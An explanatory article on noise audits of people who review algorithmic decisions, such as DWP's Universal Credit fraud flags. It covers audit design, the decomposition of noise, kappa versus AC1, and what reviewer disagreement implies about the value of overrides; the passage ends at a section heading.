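# Noise audits of human reviewers of automated decisions

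## What a noise audit is and why reviewers of algorithms are audited

A noise audit measures how much decisions differ when several people judge the same cases independently, or when one person judges the same case twice. Most audits have been of professionals who work unaided, such as insurance underwriters and judges. The method applies equally to people who check an algorithm's output and can follow it or depart from it, as some now do in benefit offices, courts, hospitals and banks.

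Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) employs such reviewers. New claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment. A machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk. An employee then reads the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes this human decision as the "ultimate safeguard". It reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

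Suppose the model flags a request from someone who opened a bank account last week and moved house the week before. One employee reads the file, decides that the new tenancy explains both, and pays. A colleague reads the same file, sees a new account and an address with no history, and refuses. The claimant, the evidence and the rules are the same, so the difference in their decisions must come from the employees.

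The high risk score in this example is a flag, which is an algorithm's output that sends a case to a human reviewer. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. The employee who pays has overridden the flag, and the one who refuses has not. DWP does not show its employees the score or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes in some requests that the model scored as low risk. In many other systems, the reviewer can see the score.

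### Noise and bias

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a 2021 McKinsey Quarterly interview with the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Sibony points out that if two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. Disagreement between film critics isn't noise, because people don't mind it.

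Bias is error that runs in the same direction on average. In Sibony's example of a kitchen renovation, everyone involved underestimates how long it will take. The average shortfall is the bias, and the spread of their estimates is the noise. A benefit office can have both. Its employees may, as a group, refuse too many people with new bank accounts and still disagree about which of them to refuse.

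Noise comes in several forms:

- Level noise consists of differences between reviewers in average severity, or in how often they override. One employee refuses half of all flagged requests and another a fifth, although their files are alike on average.
- Pattern noise consists of differences in which cases reviewers treat severely, beyond their averages. Two employees refuse equally often, but one distrusts new bank accounts and the other distrusts shared addresses, so they refuse different people.
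- Occasion noise consists of differences between one reviewer's judgments of the same case at different times. Kahneman's example, in an interview with The Conversation, is a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one day and inconclusive on another, with nothing but the print to go on.

Ordinary management statistics reveal only part of this noise. An office can detect level noise by comparing refusal rates, provided that its employees get similar caseloads. But two employees with different patterns of judgment can have identical refusal rates, and an employee's inconsistency from day to day cannot be detected unless they judge the same file twice. Kahneman, Sibony and their co-author, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, suspect that stable pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, though they call this tentative. If they are right, an office that compares only average refusal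 rates will miss most of the noise.

Noise can be large. Sibony was most struck by the example of performance reviews. On his reading of the research, about a quarter of a rating reflects how the person performed, and the rest is noise. At an investment firm, senior leaders asked all their analysts to value one company from the same accounts. Any two valuations differed by 44 percent on average. The leaders had been unaware of this, which was not unusual. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10 percent, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. An audit at an insurance company found several times that. All of these figures come from people who judged without an algorithm, so they give reason to suspect noise among reviewers of algorithms but do not measure it.

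The term "noise audit" is recent. Kahneman spent most of a fifty-year career on bias and turned to noise only around 2014. *Noise* (2016), a Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, brought the idea to managers. It opens with the story of a longtime customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, received two very different quotes and gave the business to a competitor. A noise audit deliberately makes many such duplicate submissions. The book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, brought the term to a wide public. Some commentators reasonably doubted that the concept was new, because psychologists had for decades measured much the same thing under the name "inter-rater reliability".

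### Why a person comes after the algorithm

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes a common design for catching an algorithm's mistakes, in which an automated check sends untrustworthy predictions to a human expert. The check can fail by sending the expert a case that the model got right, which wastes the expert's time, or by letting a wrong prediction through. A wrong prediction that reaches the expert counts as correctly sent, which makes sense if the expert then gets the case right. But if one expert would correct the prediction and another would accept it, whether the error is corrected depends on which expert reviews it.

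Reviewers may also have private information, which means facts about a case that the algorithm lacks. According to the entry for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* in the British government's register of algorithms, the model uses real-time claim data, whereas the employee reviews all available and relevant information. If forty people have claimed from one address, a model may classify the claims as a fraud ring, but an employee who knows that the address is a hostel can pay them.

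European Union law gives a further reason to audit reviewers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects on them are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, but when the exception rests on a contract or the person's consent, that person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Regulators require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them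 can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on its output) and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. These duties do not apply yet. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), a regulation adopted in July 2026 moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under product safety law. The European Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22 itself, but the governments' draft appeared to have dropped that change by March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EU governments settled their negotiating position on the wider GDPR proposal in October, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that talks with the European Parliament had not yet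 begun.

Almost everything in Article 14 concerns what a single overseer can understand and do. An overseer could meet every one of these requirements and still decide half of the difficult cases differently from a colleague. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Authorities that follow the rule will also produce a record of how often two reviewers of the same output disagree. For other high-risk systems, someone has to collect that record deliberately.

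### Measuring disagreement without the right answer

Kahneman and Sibony recommend algorithms as one remedy for noise. Unless someone changes it, an algorithm gives the same answer to the same inputs, regardless of the weather or who is on duty. A human who reviews the cases it flags brings the variation back in those cases, where the person concerned may have the most to lose.

If the outcome of a flagged case depends on which reviewer gets it, an override may reflect the reviewer rather than the case. People who defend human review usually treat an override as a sign that the reviewer noticed an error or a fact that the algorithm lacked. An organisation can't confirm this by counting overrides, because a reviewer with good information that the algorithm lacks and a reviewer who is merely lenient can both approve 40 percent of flagged requests.

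Reviewers' decisions affect more than the individual claimant, because organisations also use them to judge the algorithm. DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee goes on to refuse payment, so its fairness checks and its finding that the model is 2.9 times better than a control sample at identifying fraud both depend on those refusals. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, yet employees refused payment to flagged people in both groups at about the same rate. It flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but employees refused payment to flagged people in the older group only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some groups and decided to retrain it.

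Random error among the employees would distort such comparisons. In an invented example, 40 percent of flagged requests in one group and 20 percent in another are fraudulent, so the true ratio is 0.5. If employees get one request in five wrong in both groups, they will refuse 44 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second. The ratio becomes 0.73, which makes the model look fairer between the groups than it is. DWP's assessment does not report how often two employees would agree on the same request, so nobody can correct for this error from the published numbers.

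It would be hard to check whether the employees' decisions are correct, because when one of them refuses an advance, the department pays nothing and may never learn whether the request was honest. Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (April 2026) that employees had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5 million. A spokesperson for the department told Trendall that "Real people always make the final call". A noise audit could estimate how many of those requests a different employee would have paid, and it would not need to establish which claimants were honest.

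The main attraction of a noise audit is that it only requires giving the same files to several employees, keeping them from conferring, and counting how often they differ. The count also gives a minimum for their errors. If two employees decide the same 100 requests, each either fraudulent or honest, and differ on 20, one of them is wrong on each of those 20. Together they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions. The real number could be far higher, since both may be wrong on some of the 80 requests where they agree.

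The main limit also comes from having no right answer to compare against. An audit cannot distinguish reviewers who agree because they are correct from reviewers who agree because they share a mistake. If Kahneman's fingerprint analyst changes a verdict after hearing what the ballistics evidence suggests, Kahneman calls that bias, not noise. A risk score on a reviewer's screen can likewise bias all reviewers in the same direction. Fifty reviewers who approve whatever the machine recommends would get a perfect result in a noise audit, yet European regulators do not count such token review as human involvement. Low noise is therefore weak evidence that review is working, unless something else shows that the reviewers are thinking for themselves.

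Disagreement is ambiguous too, though less so. It shows that the outcome depends on the reviewer, but not which reviewer is right. The employee who recognises the hostel may be the only one of ten to pay, and the audit would count that decision the same way as a careless one.

Direct evidence on any of this is scarce, as researchers have seldom looked for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book-length study from October 2026, treats human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies and examines what must be true of the human for that safeguard to be real. *Beyond accuracy*, a November 2026 paper on how public services should assure themselves about AI, includes an experiment on which of a model's outputs are routed to a human reviewer. The experiment did not observe what reviewers then decided, which the paper leaves to further work.

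## How to run an audit and score disagreement

Most methods for scoring a noise audit come from psychology and medicine, and the evidence about how well they work comes from studies of people judging without an algorithm. Auditing people who can override an algorithm requires a few changes, mostly to what goes into the case file.

### Choosing and freezing the cases

The auditor divides the flagged cases into bands by score and draws cases at random from each band. If most flagged cases score just above the threshold, a simple random sample will contain few of the highest-scoring cases, on which reviewers may behave differently. The auditor can take one in ten cases from the lowest band and one in two from the highest. To estimate disagreement for the whole office, the auditor then counts each low-band case ten times and each high-band case twice.

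*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a sample of this kind. A machine scores every case, each case in a random sample drawn with known probabilities gets two human labels, and a random part of that sample also gets an adjudicated verdict. Because the researchers set the probabilities, their estimates don't depend on the machine's scores being right. A noise audit doesn't need the adjudicated verdicts, but an organisation that collects some can also estimate the mistakes its reviewers share.

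Many auditors write cases instead of sampling them. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, a summary of the procedure in the book *Noise*, treats preparing the case materials as the most important step, because nobody will trust the results if the cases don't resemble real work. Closed cases from the files are realistic, but the auditor has to leave out any that a reviewer has already handled.

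Every reviewer must see the same file. The auditor saves the documents as they stood on one date, along with the algorithm's output and the screen that displayed it. If the algorithm's output can vary between runs, every reviewer gets the same saved run. The file should show what reviewers see in ordinary work. DWP hides the score from its employees, so an audit there would hide it too. Where reviewers normally see a score, the auditor can remove it for a random half of them to learn how much of their agreement comes from the score.

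Because the evidence is frozen, the audit measures how differently employees judge it but doesn't measure how differently they gather it. An employee who would normally telephone the claimant can't do so in the audit, and two employees who would have asked different questions read identical answers.

Some cases can't be saved for several reviewers to judge later. In the Netherlands, officers of the child protection board complete a risk instrument, the LIJ, to predict whether a young suspect will reoffend. It has almost 200 questions, and answering them takes several working days of reading police files and interviewing the young person and a caretaker. In *Factors Affecting Efficiency of Interrater Reliability Estimates from Planned Missing Data Designs*, Jorgensen, van der Ark and ten Hove explain that recording the interviews would have been too ethically risky, so several officers had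 to observe the same interview live.

### Collecting independent decisions

Kahneman and colleagues ran their audits at two financial firms, with about 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other. Each person spent about half a day on two to four cases and put a dollar amount on each, as they would in their normal work. Everyone took part on the same day so that word could not spread. To prevent collusion, the researchers did not tell participants that the study concerned reliability. At one firm, they described the study's goals as understanding how employees think, improving their tools and helping colleagues communicate.

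The Uncertainty Project also advises calling the exercise a "decision making study" and promising that nobody will see individual answers. The auditor still needs to give each reviewer a code, because fully anonymous answers can't be matched across two sittings. Kahneman and colleagues recommend including every member of the unit, which also keeps the auditor from assuming that veterans are consistent. Among professionals with at least five years in the job, average disagreement was 46 percent at one firm and 62 percent at the other, about the same as for all participants.

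Neither firm's audit included repeats, but an audit that covers overrides should. Some weeks after the first sitting, the auditor gives reviewers a random selection of the same files in a new order, changing the names and reference numbers but nothing that bears on the decision. The interval has to be long enough for reviewers to forget the files and short enough that the rules stay the same. If a reviewer recognises a repeat and copies the earlier answer, the audit will understate occasion noise. If the second decision has no effect on the claimant, the auditor can instead put the repeats in the live queue, where reviewers won't take the extra care that people take in a study.

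Before anyone sees results, the auditor asks managers how much disagreement they expect and how much they would accept, and records their answers. Without that record, a manager can look at any result and feel unsurprised. Executives at the two firms Kahneman and colleagues studied expected differences of 5 to 10 percent and considered that acceptable. The audits found 48 and 60 percent. For overrides, the auditor can ask, "If one reviewer overrides ten flags, how many of those ten would a colleague also override?"

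### Full and partly overlapping designs

In a full design, every reviewer judges every case. Six reviewers and 60 files make 360 judgments, which few offices can spare. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) gives a plan that needs only 120 judgments for the same number of reviewers and files. Each reviewer judges 20 files, and each file goes to two reviewers. If the auditor spreads the pairs evenly, each of the 15 possible pairs shares four files. Four files are far too few to show how well those two people agree, but the auditor pools all the pairs.

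Having reviewers judge overlapping sets of files lets the auditor separate level noise from pattern noise. If each file went to two people who judged nothing else, the auditor couldn't tell whether a high rating came from a reviewer who was severe in general (level noise) or one who was severe about that file (pattern noise).

Jorgensen and colleagues simulated how best to allocate a fixed total of 384 ratings. For a reliability whose true value was 0.64, the 95 percent interval was 0.20 wide on average when two or four people rated each case, and 0.23 wide when eight did. Having fewer raters per case narrowed the interval slightly because the same number of ratings covered more cases. The response scale mattered about as much. The interval was 0.19 wide for continuous ratings and 0.23 wide for a few ordered categories. An auditor of overrides can therefore gain precision by asking for a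 rating from 0 to 100 alongside the yes or no. For the Dutch instrument, the team chose four officers per young person and only two young people per officer, because officers' time was the scarcest resource.

A full design is still better for a small team, and it is the only design that shows what share of the whole team would override each case.

### Splitting the noise in numerical judgments

When reviewers give a number, the standard model treats each judgment as a sum:

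Y = M + C + R + I + O

M is the average of all judgments. C is the case effect, the amount by which reviewers as a group rate this case above or below M. R is the reviewer effect, the reviewer's general severity. I is the reviewer-by-case effect, the reviewer's lasting reaction to this kind of case beyond their general severity. O is the occasion effect, the influence of whatever was different about that day.

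Differences in C are what an organisation wants, because cases differ. The other three effects are noise. If they are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book's ideas to radiation oncology, groups the last two terms as pattern noise.

In the invented table below, two employees rate two flagged files for likelihood of fraud, from 0 to 100, and rate them again a month later.

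| Reviewer | File 1, first pass | File 1, second pass | File 2, first pass | File 2, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 70 | 60 |

The files average 40 and 60, and the overall average is 50. Reviewer A averages 55 and Reviewer B averages 45. Each reviewer is 5 points from that overall average, so level noise² is 5² = 25.

If severity were the only difference, A would average 45 on File 1 and 65 on File 2. A actually averages 55 on both, 10 points too high on File 1 and 10 too low on File 2. B is off by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so stable pattern noise² is 10² = 100. Each single rating lies 5 points from that reviewer's own average for that file, so occasion noise² is 25. The total is 150, and system noise is the square root of that, about 12 points.

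If the office had stopped after the first pass, level noise² would still be 25, but the ratings would differ by 15 points from what the file averages and each reviewer's severity predict, leaving 225 for everything else. The second pass alone would leave only 25. Neither figure is the stable pattern noise, which is 100. In a single pass, I and O always occur together, and no calculation can separate them. For this reason, ten Hove and colleagues fold random error into the reviewer-by-case term when each person rates each case once. The same limit applies to Kahneman and colleagues' one-day audits, which could measure how much participants differed, but not how much of that difference would have changed by the following week.

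*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models the people who label data for machine learning in a similar way. In one example, an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one trial and false on the next. The paper's basic model has terms for the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies and the situation, but none for an annotator's lasting disagreement with others about particular items. An audit of reviewers should include a term for this pattern noise, since it may be the largest part of the noise the audit is looking for.

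The arithmetic above treats the two people, two files and two days as if they were the only ones. A real audit has only a sample of each, and chance differences in a small sample inflate the estimates. Statistical software corrects for this. For continuous ratings with partial overlap, Ten Hove and colleagues found maximum likelihood (choosing the variances that make the observed ratings most probable) worked best. For yes/no answers, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark prefer a slower Bayesian simulation method in *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*.

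### Noise as part of total error

Noise matters for accuracy because of an identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If the correct rating for File 1 was 30, the four ratings of 60, 50, 20 and 30 have errors of 30, 20, −10 and 0. The squares of these errors average 350. The mean error, or bias, is 10, so bias² is 100. The variance of the ratings around their mean of 40 is 250. Bias² and variance always add up to the mean squared error, which here is 350.

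Bias can differ from case to case, so the auditor has to apply the identity to each case and then average the results. If the office overrates half its cases and underrates the other half by the same amount, its overall bias is zero even though its rating of every case is biased.

The noise term in mean squared error doesn't depend on the correct answer. If an office removes 100 points of noise² without changing the average judgment of each case, its mean squared error therefore falls by 100. This holds only for squared error, which counts a miss of 20 as four times as bad as a miss of 10 and treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Real costs may not follow that rule. Kahneman and colleagues asked executives at one organisation what it would cost to assess a $100,000 case at $115,000, or at $85,000. Added up over a year's assessments, their estimates came to billions.

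### The noise index

Managers rarely think in squared units, so Kahneman and colleagues reported a noise index, the gap between two judgments divided by their mean. Assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50 percent. The auditor repeats this for every pair of people who judged the case and takes the average. In an underwriting example from Insurance Thought Leadership, annual premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 differ by $7,200 and average $13,100. The index is 55 percent, which was also the typical difference in the insurer's audit.

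If judgments follow a bell curve, the index is about 13 percent larger than the standard deviation as a share of the mean, so an index of 55 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of about 49 percent of the mean.

The noise index, which divides the gap between two judgments by their average, suits money better than ratings. A gap of 10 points gives 50 percent if the ratings are 15 and 25, but 11 percent if they are 85 and 95, and a rating of zero paired with any positive rating gives 200 percent. The index also mixes the three kinds of noise together. Two firms with the same index could need different remedies, one because some of its underwriters always set high premiums and the other because its underwriters disagree about which risks are dangerous.

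### Yes/no overrides

Most reviewers of algorithms make a binary decision: they override or they don't. Let p be the share of reviewers who would override a given case, and P the average of p over all cases, which is the office's override rate. Two reviewers drawn at random disagree if the first overrides and the second doesn't, with probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, with the same probability. Averaged over cases, the chance that a pair disagrees is

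D = 2E[p(1 − p)]

where E means the average over cases. With a small panel, the auditor should count actual pairs. If three of ten reviewers override a case, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47 percent, whereas putting p = 0.3 into the formula gives 42 percent, because it allows a reviewer to be paired with himself or herself.

Raw agreement, 1 − D, is hard to interpret when overrides are rare. Vach and Gerke (2023) calculate in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that two people who each say yes to 90 percent of cases, independently of each other, will agree 82 percent of the time. The same is true if they each say yes to 10 percent. Two reviewers who each override one flag in ten at random would both accept 81 percent of flags and both override 1 percent, and a manager might mistake that 82 percent agreement for consistent judgment.

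Kappa corrects for this by comparing actual disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce at the same override rate, 2P(1 − P):

kappa = 1 − D / (2P(1 − P))

Kappa is 0 for the dice-rollers and 1 for reviewers who always agree. It also equals the variance of p between cases divided by P(1 − P), which is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from the cases. In the numerical model, the counterpart of this yes/no measure is the variance of C divided by the total variance.

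If two reviewers each override 10 of the same 100 flagged cases and agree on 90, their disagreement rate is 0.10. The rate expected by chance is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. The reviewers override the same 5 cases, and each overrides another 5 alone, so the second reviewer repeats only half of the first one's overrides. The other 85 cases they agree on are ones that both accepted.

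Cohen's original kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own override rate, while the version above uses one shared rate for both. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* identifies the shared-rate version as an older coefficient, Scott's pi. The choice usually makes little difference. In an example from *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of the statistician Kilem Gwet's handbook, one rater puts 55 of 100 people in a category, the other puts 40 there, and they agree on 75. Cohen's kappa is 0.51 and the shared-rate version is 0.50. The shared-rate version suits a noise audit better because it counts a difference in override rates fully as disagreement.

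### Splitting the noise in overrides

Repeats also allow occasion noise to be separated from total noise in binary decisions. The variance is half the disagreement rate. If two different reviewers disagree on 10 percent of cases, total noise² is 0.05. If reviewers reverse their own decisions on 6 percent of repeats, occasion noise² is 0.03, or 60 percent of the total.

Level noise is the variance of reviewers' override rates. If a third of the reviewers override 5 percent of flags, a third 10 percent and a third 15 percent, the most active override three times as often as the least active, but the variance is only about 0.0017, or 3 percent of the total noise. Stable pattern noise makes up 37 percent and occasion noise the other 60 percent. A dashboard of override rates would therefore draw attention to level noise, the smallest of the three components.

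Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, split noise differently and had trouble measuring pattern noise. They measured level noise similarly, as the standard deviation of annotators' average answers. For pattern noise, they first used the standard deviation of the average answer to each question, but noticed that it can be above zero even when everyone agrees. It is 0.49, for example, when annotators unanimously judge 60 sentences plausible and 40 implausible. They replaced it with a measure that takes the standard deviation of answers to each question and then the standard deviation of those figures. This is zero under perfect agreement, but it is also zero if annotators split evenly on every question. The average of p(1 − p) avoids both problems.

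### Rare overrides and the alternatives to kappa

Kappa falls as overrides become rarer, even if raw agreement stays the same. The table shows this for two reviewers who agree on 90 percent of cases and have the same override rate. It also includes Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure.

| Override rate | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | AC1 | First reviewer's overrides that the second repeats |
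|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 5% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls high agreement with low kappa a "highly contradictory result". Supporters of AC1 regard this as a defect in kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88 to 100 percent of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas ranged from 0.57 to 1, while their AC1 values ranged from 0.76 to 1 and stayed closer to the raw percentages.

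The dispute is about what "chance" means. Kappa defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if two people decided every case at random while keeping their usual override rates. Gwet assumes that people guess on only some cases, as if tossing a fair coin, and estimates how many from how evenly the answers split. When nearly all the answers are the same, he infers that there was little guessing and deducts little for chance. In the chapter from his handbook, he also objects that kappa's formula for chance agreement has a clear meaning only if the two raters are independent.

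Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 in effect subtracts expected disagreement, whereas kappa subtracts expected agreement, so rarity has the opposite effect on AC1. Their argument is the stronger one for overrides.

The two reviewers in the table's last row never override the same case, so a kappa of −0.05 is a reasonable score for them, but their AC1 is 0.89. The reviewers who ignore the files and roll dice would get an AC1 of 0.78.

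Verbal labels add to the confusion. Landis and Koch's popular scale, which they admitted was arbitrary, labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect". The reviewers who repeat half of each other's overrides have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, but they leave open whether AC1 could be a useful supplement with its own labels.

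Krippendorff's alpha also divides actual disagreement by expected disagreement, but it accepts any number of reviewers, several types of scale and missing judgments, so it suits audits in which reviewers' cases only partly overlap. Gwet shows that it can be almost as simple to calculate as older coefficients. For two reviewers and yes/no answers, alpha is the shared-rate kappa with a small correction for sample size. In the example with 100 cases, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444, so alpha is just as sensitive to rare overrides.

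No single coefficient replaces the counts of cases that both reviewers overrode, that only one overrode and that neither overrode. If an auditor publishes these counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### How many cases

In an audit of 100 cases with a 10 percent override rate, each reviewer overrides only about ten, so kappa depends on very few files. In the example above, the two reviewers shared five of their ten overrides. Kappa would have been 0.67 if they had shared seven and 0.22 if they had shared three. The usual large-sample formula gives the observed kappa a 95 percent interval of about 0.16 to 0.73, which runs from slight to substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 either way would take roughly 830 cases, or about 310 if reviewers overrode half of all flags.

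Sample sizes from other fields can therefore mislead. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee prostheses, took its target of 59 cases from a published table for kappa. If reviewers override 10 percent of flagged cases, each would override only about six out of 59.

An auditor can save effort by sampling more heavily from cases that reviewers are likely to override, but only with the weights described earlier. Suppose that all reviewers accept 80 percent of flags and that half of them would override each of the other 20 percent, the contested cases. The override rate is 10 percent and kappa is 0.44. If the auditor fills half the sample with contested cases and leaves out the weights, kappa drops to 0.33. If the whole sample is contested, it drops to 0, although the reviewers haven't changed.

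## What disagreement implies about the information in overrides

Disagreement between reviewers limits how well their overrides can track an algorithm's mistakes. If two reviewers often decide the same file differently, part of each decision depends on the reviewer rather than the file. Averaged over all reviewers, that part is unrelated to whether the algorithm was wrong. An auditor who knows kappa can calculate the limit without knowing which outputs were wrong.

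### The limit that kappa sets

Let O be 1 if a reviewer overrides a case and 0 otherwise. Let W be 1 if the algorithm's output was wrong and 0 if it was right. As before, p is the share of reviewers who would override a given case, and P is the average of p.

Suppose the office assigns cases to reviewers at random and the reviewers don't confer. Who gets a case then has nothing to do with whether the output was wrong, so O can be related to W only through p. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

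cov(O, W) = cov(p, W) ≤ SD(p) × SD(W)

Dividing by SD(O) × SD(W) gives a limit on the correlation:

corr(O, W) ≤ SD(p) / SD(O)

The variance of O is P(1 − P), because O is a yes/no variable with average P. Kappa is the variance of p divided by P(1 − P). The limit is therefore the square root of kappa:

corr(O, W) ≤ √kappa

Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, defined kappa by this ratio of variances to put yes/no diagnoses on the same footing as numerical measurements. Psychologists already knew that unreliable measurements weaken correlations, because the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. The limit on overrides follows the same logic, with W as a noise-free measurement.

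If kappa is 0, every case has the same probability p of being overridden, and overrides catch wrong outputs no more often than picking cases at random would. For the two reviewers who each overrode 10 of 100 cases, with 5 in common, kappa is 0.44, so the correlation between overrides and wrong outputs is at most 0.67.

The practical meaning of a correlation of 0.67 depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. The table shows the largest share of overrides that could fall on wrong outputs when reviewers override 10 percent of all outputs.

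| Outputs that are wrong | Kappa 0 | Kappa 0.10 | Kappa 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 38% | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 58% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 73% | 100% |

A middling kappa doesn't prove that many overrides are mistaken. If 20 percent of outputs are wrong, and each reviewer notices and overrides a random half of those but never overrides a right one, kappa is 0.44. Every override is right, and the reviewers disagree only because they notice different mistakes.

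The limit is also only as precise as the kappa. In an audit of 100 cases, an observed kappa of 0.44 had a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.73, which puts the limit on the correlation anywhere from 0.40 to 0.85. The limit applies to reviewers who get cases at random. If an office sends every case involving a hostel to the employee who knows the hostels, the correlation for its overrides can exceed the limit calculated from an audit with random assignment.

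### When overrides help

Overriding a yes/no output makes a wrong output right or a right output wrong. If reviewers override a share r of outputs, and a share q of those were wrong, accuracy changes by

r × (2q − 1)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, overrides help only when q is above one half.

Suppose an algorithm is right 80 percent of the time and a reviewer overrides 10 percent of its outputs at random. Out of every 100 outputs, the reviewer corrects two wrong ones and reverses eight right ones, so accuracy falls to 74 percent. Overrides that carry no information therefore lower accuracy, and they lower it more when the algorithm is better.

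When mistakes are rare, even good reviewers can have a low kappa and fail to improve accuracy. Kraemer gives the example of a diagnosis that catches 95 percent of true cases and correctly rules out 95 percent of the rest, for a condition that affects 5 percent of people. Its kappa is only 0.448. She thought that few medical procedures did better, and that the "poor" kappa reflected the rarity of the condition and not bad diagnosis. Suppose reviewers are equally good at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and 50 of its 1,000 outputs are wrong. On average, they fix 47.5 of the wrong outputs but spoil 47.5 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy stays at 95 percent.

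The two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful. If refusing an honest claimant is four times as bad as paying a dishonest one, paying against a flag is worthwhile when more than one flag in five is wrong, because each correct override makes up for four mistaken ones. In general, the break-even value of q is the harm from overriding a correct output divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from leaving a wrong output in place.

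An auditor can sometimes combine this rule with the limit from kappa to show that overrides do harm, without checking any individual override. If 10 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers override 10 percent, and kappa is 0.10, at most 38 percent of overrides can be right. If a wrong override is as harmful as an uncorrected error, the office would do better to accept every output. With those rates, kappa has to exceed 0.20 before overrides can help. If 20 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers still override 10 percent, that threshold falls to 0.06. The auditor therefore needs a rough estimate of the algorithm's error rate, which can come from checking a random sample of outputs.

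### Agreement without information

When kappa is high, overrides can carry more information about which flags are wrong, but they may still carry none. Suppose an office trains its employees to pay whenever a landlord has written a letter of support. They will all override the same flags, so kappa will be 1. If fraudsters are as likely as honest tenants to have letters, the correlation between overrides and wrong flags will be 0.

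Reviewers can also agree because they all rely on the same signal from the algorithm. If the screen shows how confident the algorithm is, and everyone overrides its low-confidence outputs, kappa will again be high. The office could get the same result by reversing those outputs automatically.

An experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows that people can follow an algorithm's predictions and still use little of the information in them. It measured the useful information in different decisions as a share of the most that anyone could have extracted from the available cues. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent, the decisions of unaided people about 15 percent, and the decisions of people who saw the AI's predictions only 30 percent. The paper concludes that participants were relying on the predictions without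 processing the information in them. The unaided participants had also relied on different cues than the AI did, so their judgments could in principle have complemented its predictions.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can combine human and AI predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement if their errors are negatively correlated, meaning they tend to err in opposite directions. This works even if the decision-maker doesn't know exactly how good each source is. A reviewer who defers to the algorithm has nearly the opposite pattern, because most of the reviewer's errors are copied from the algorithm. The auditor needs a sample of cases with known answers to measure how much the two sets of errors overlap.

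### Skill that disagreement hides

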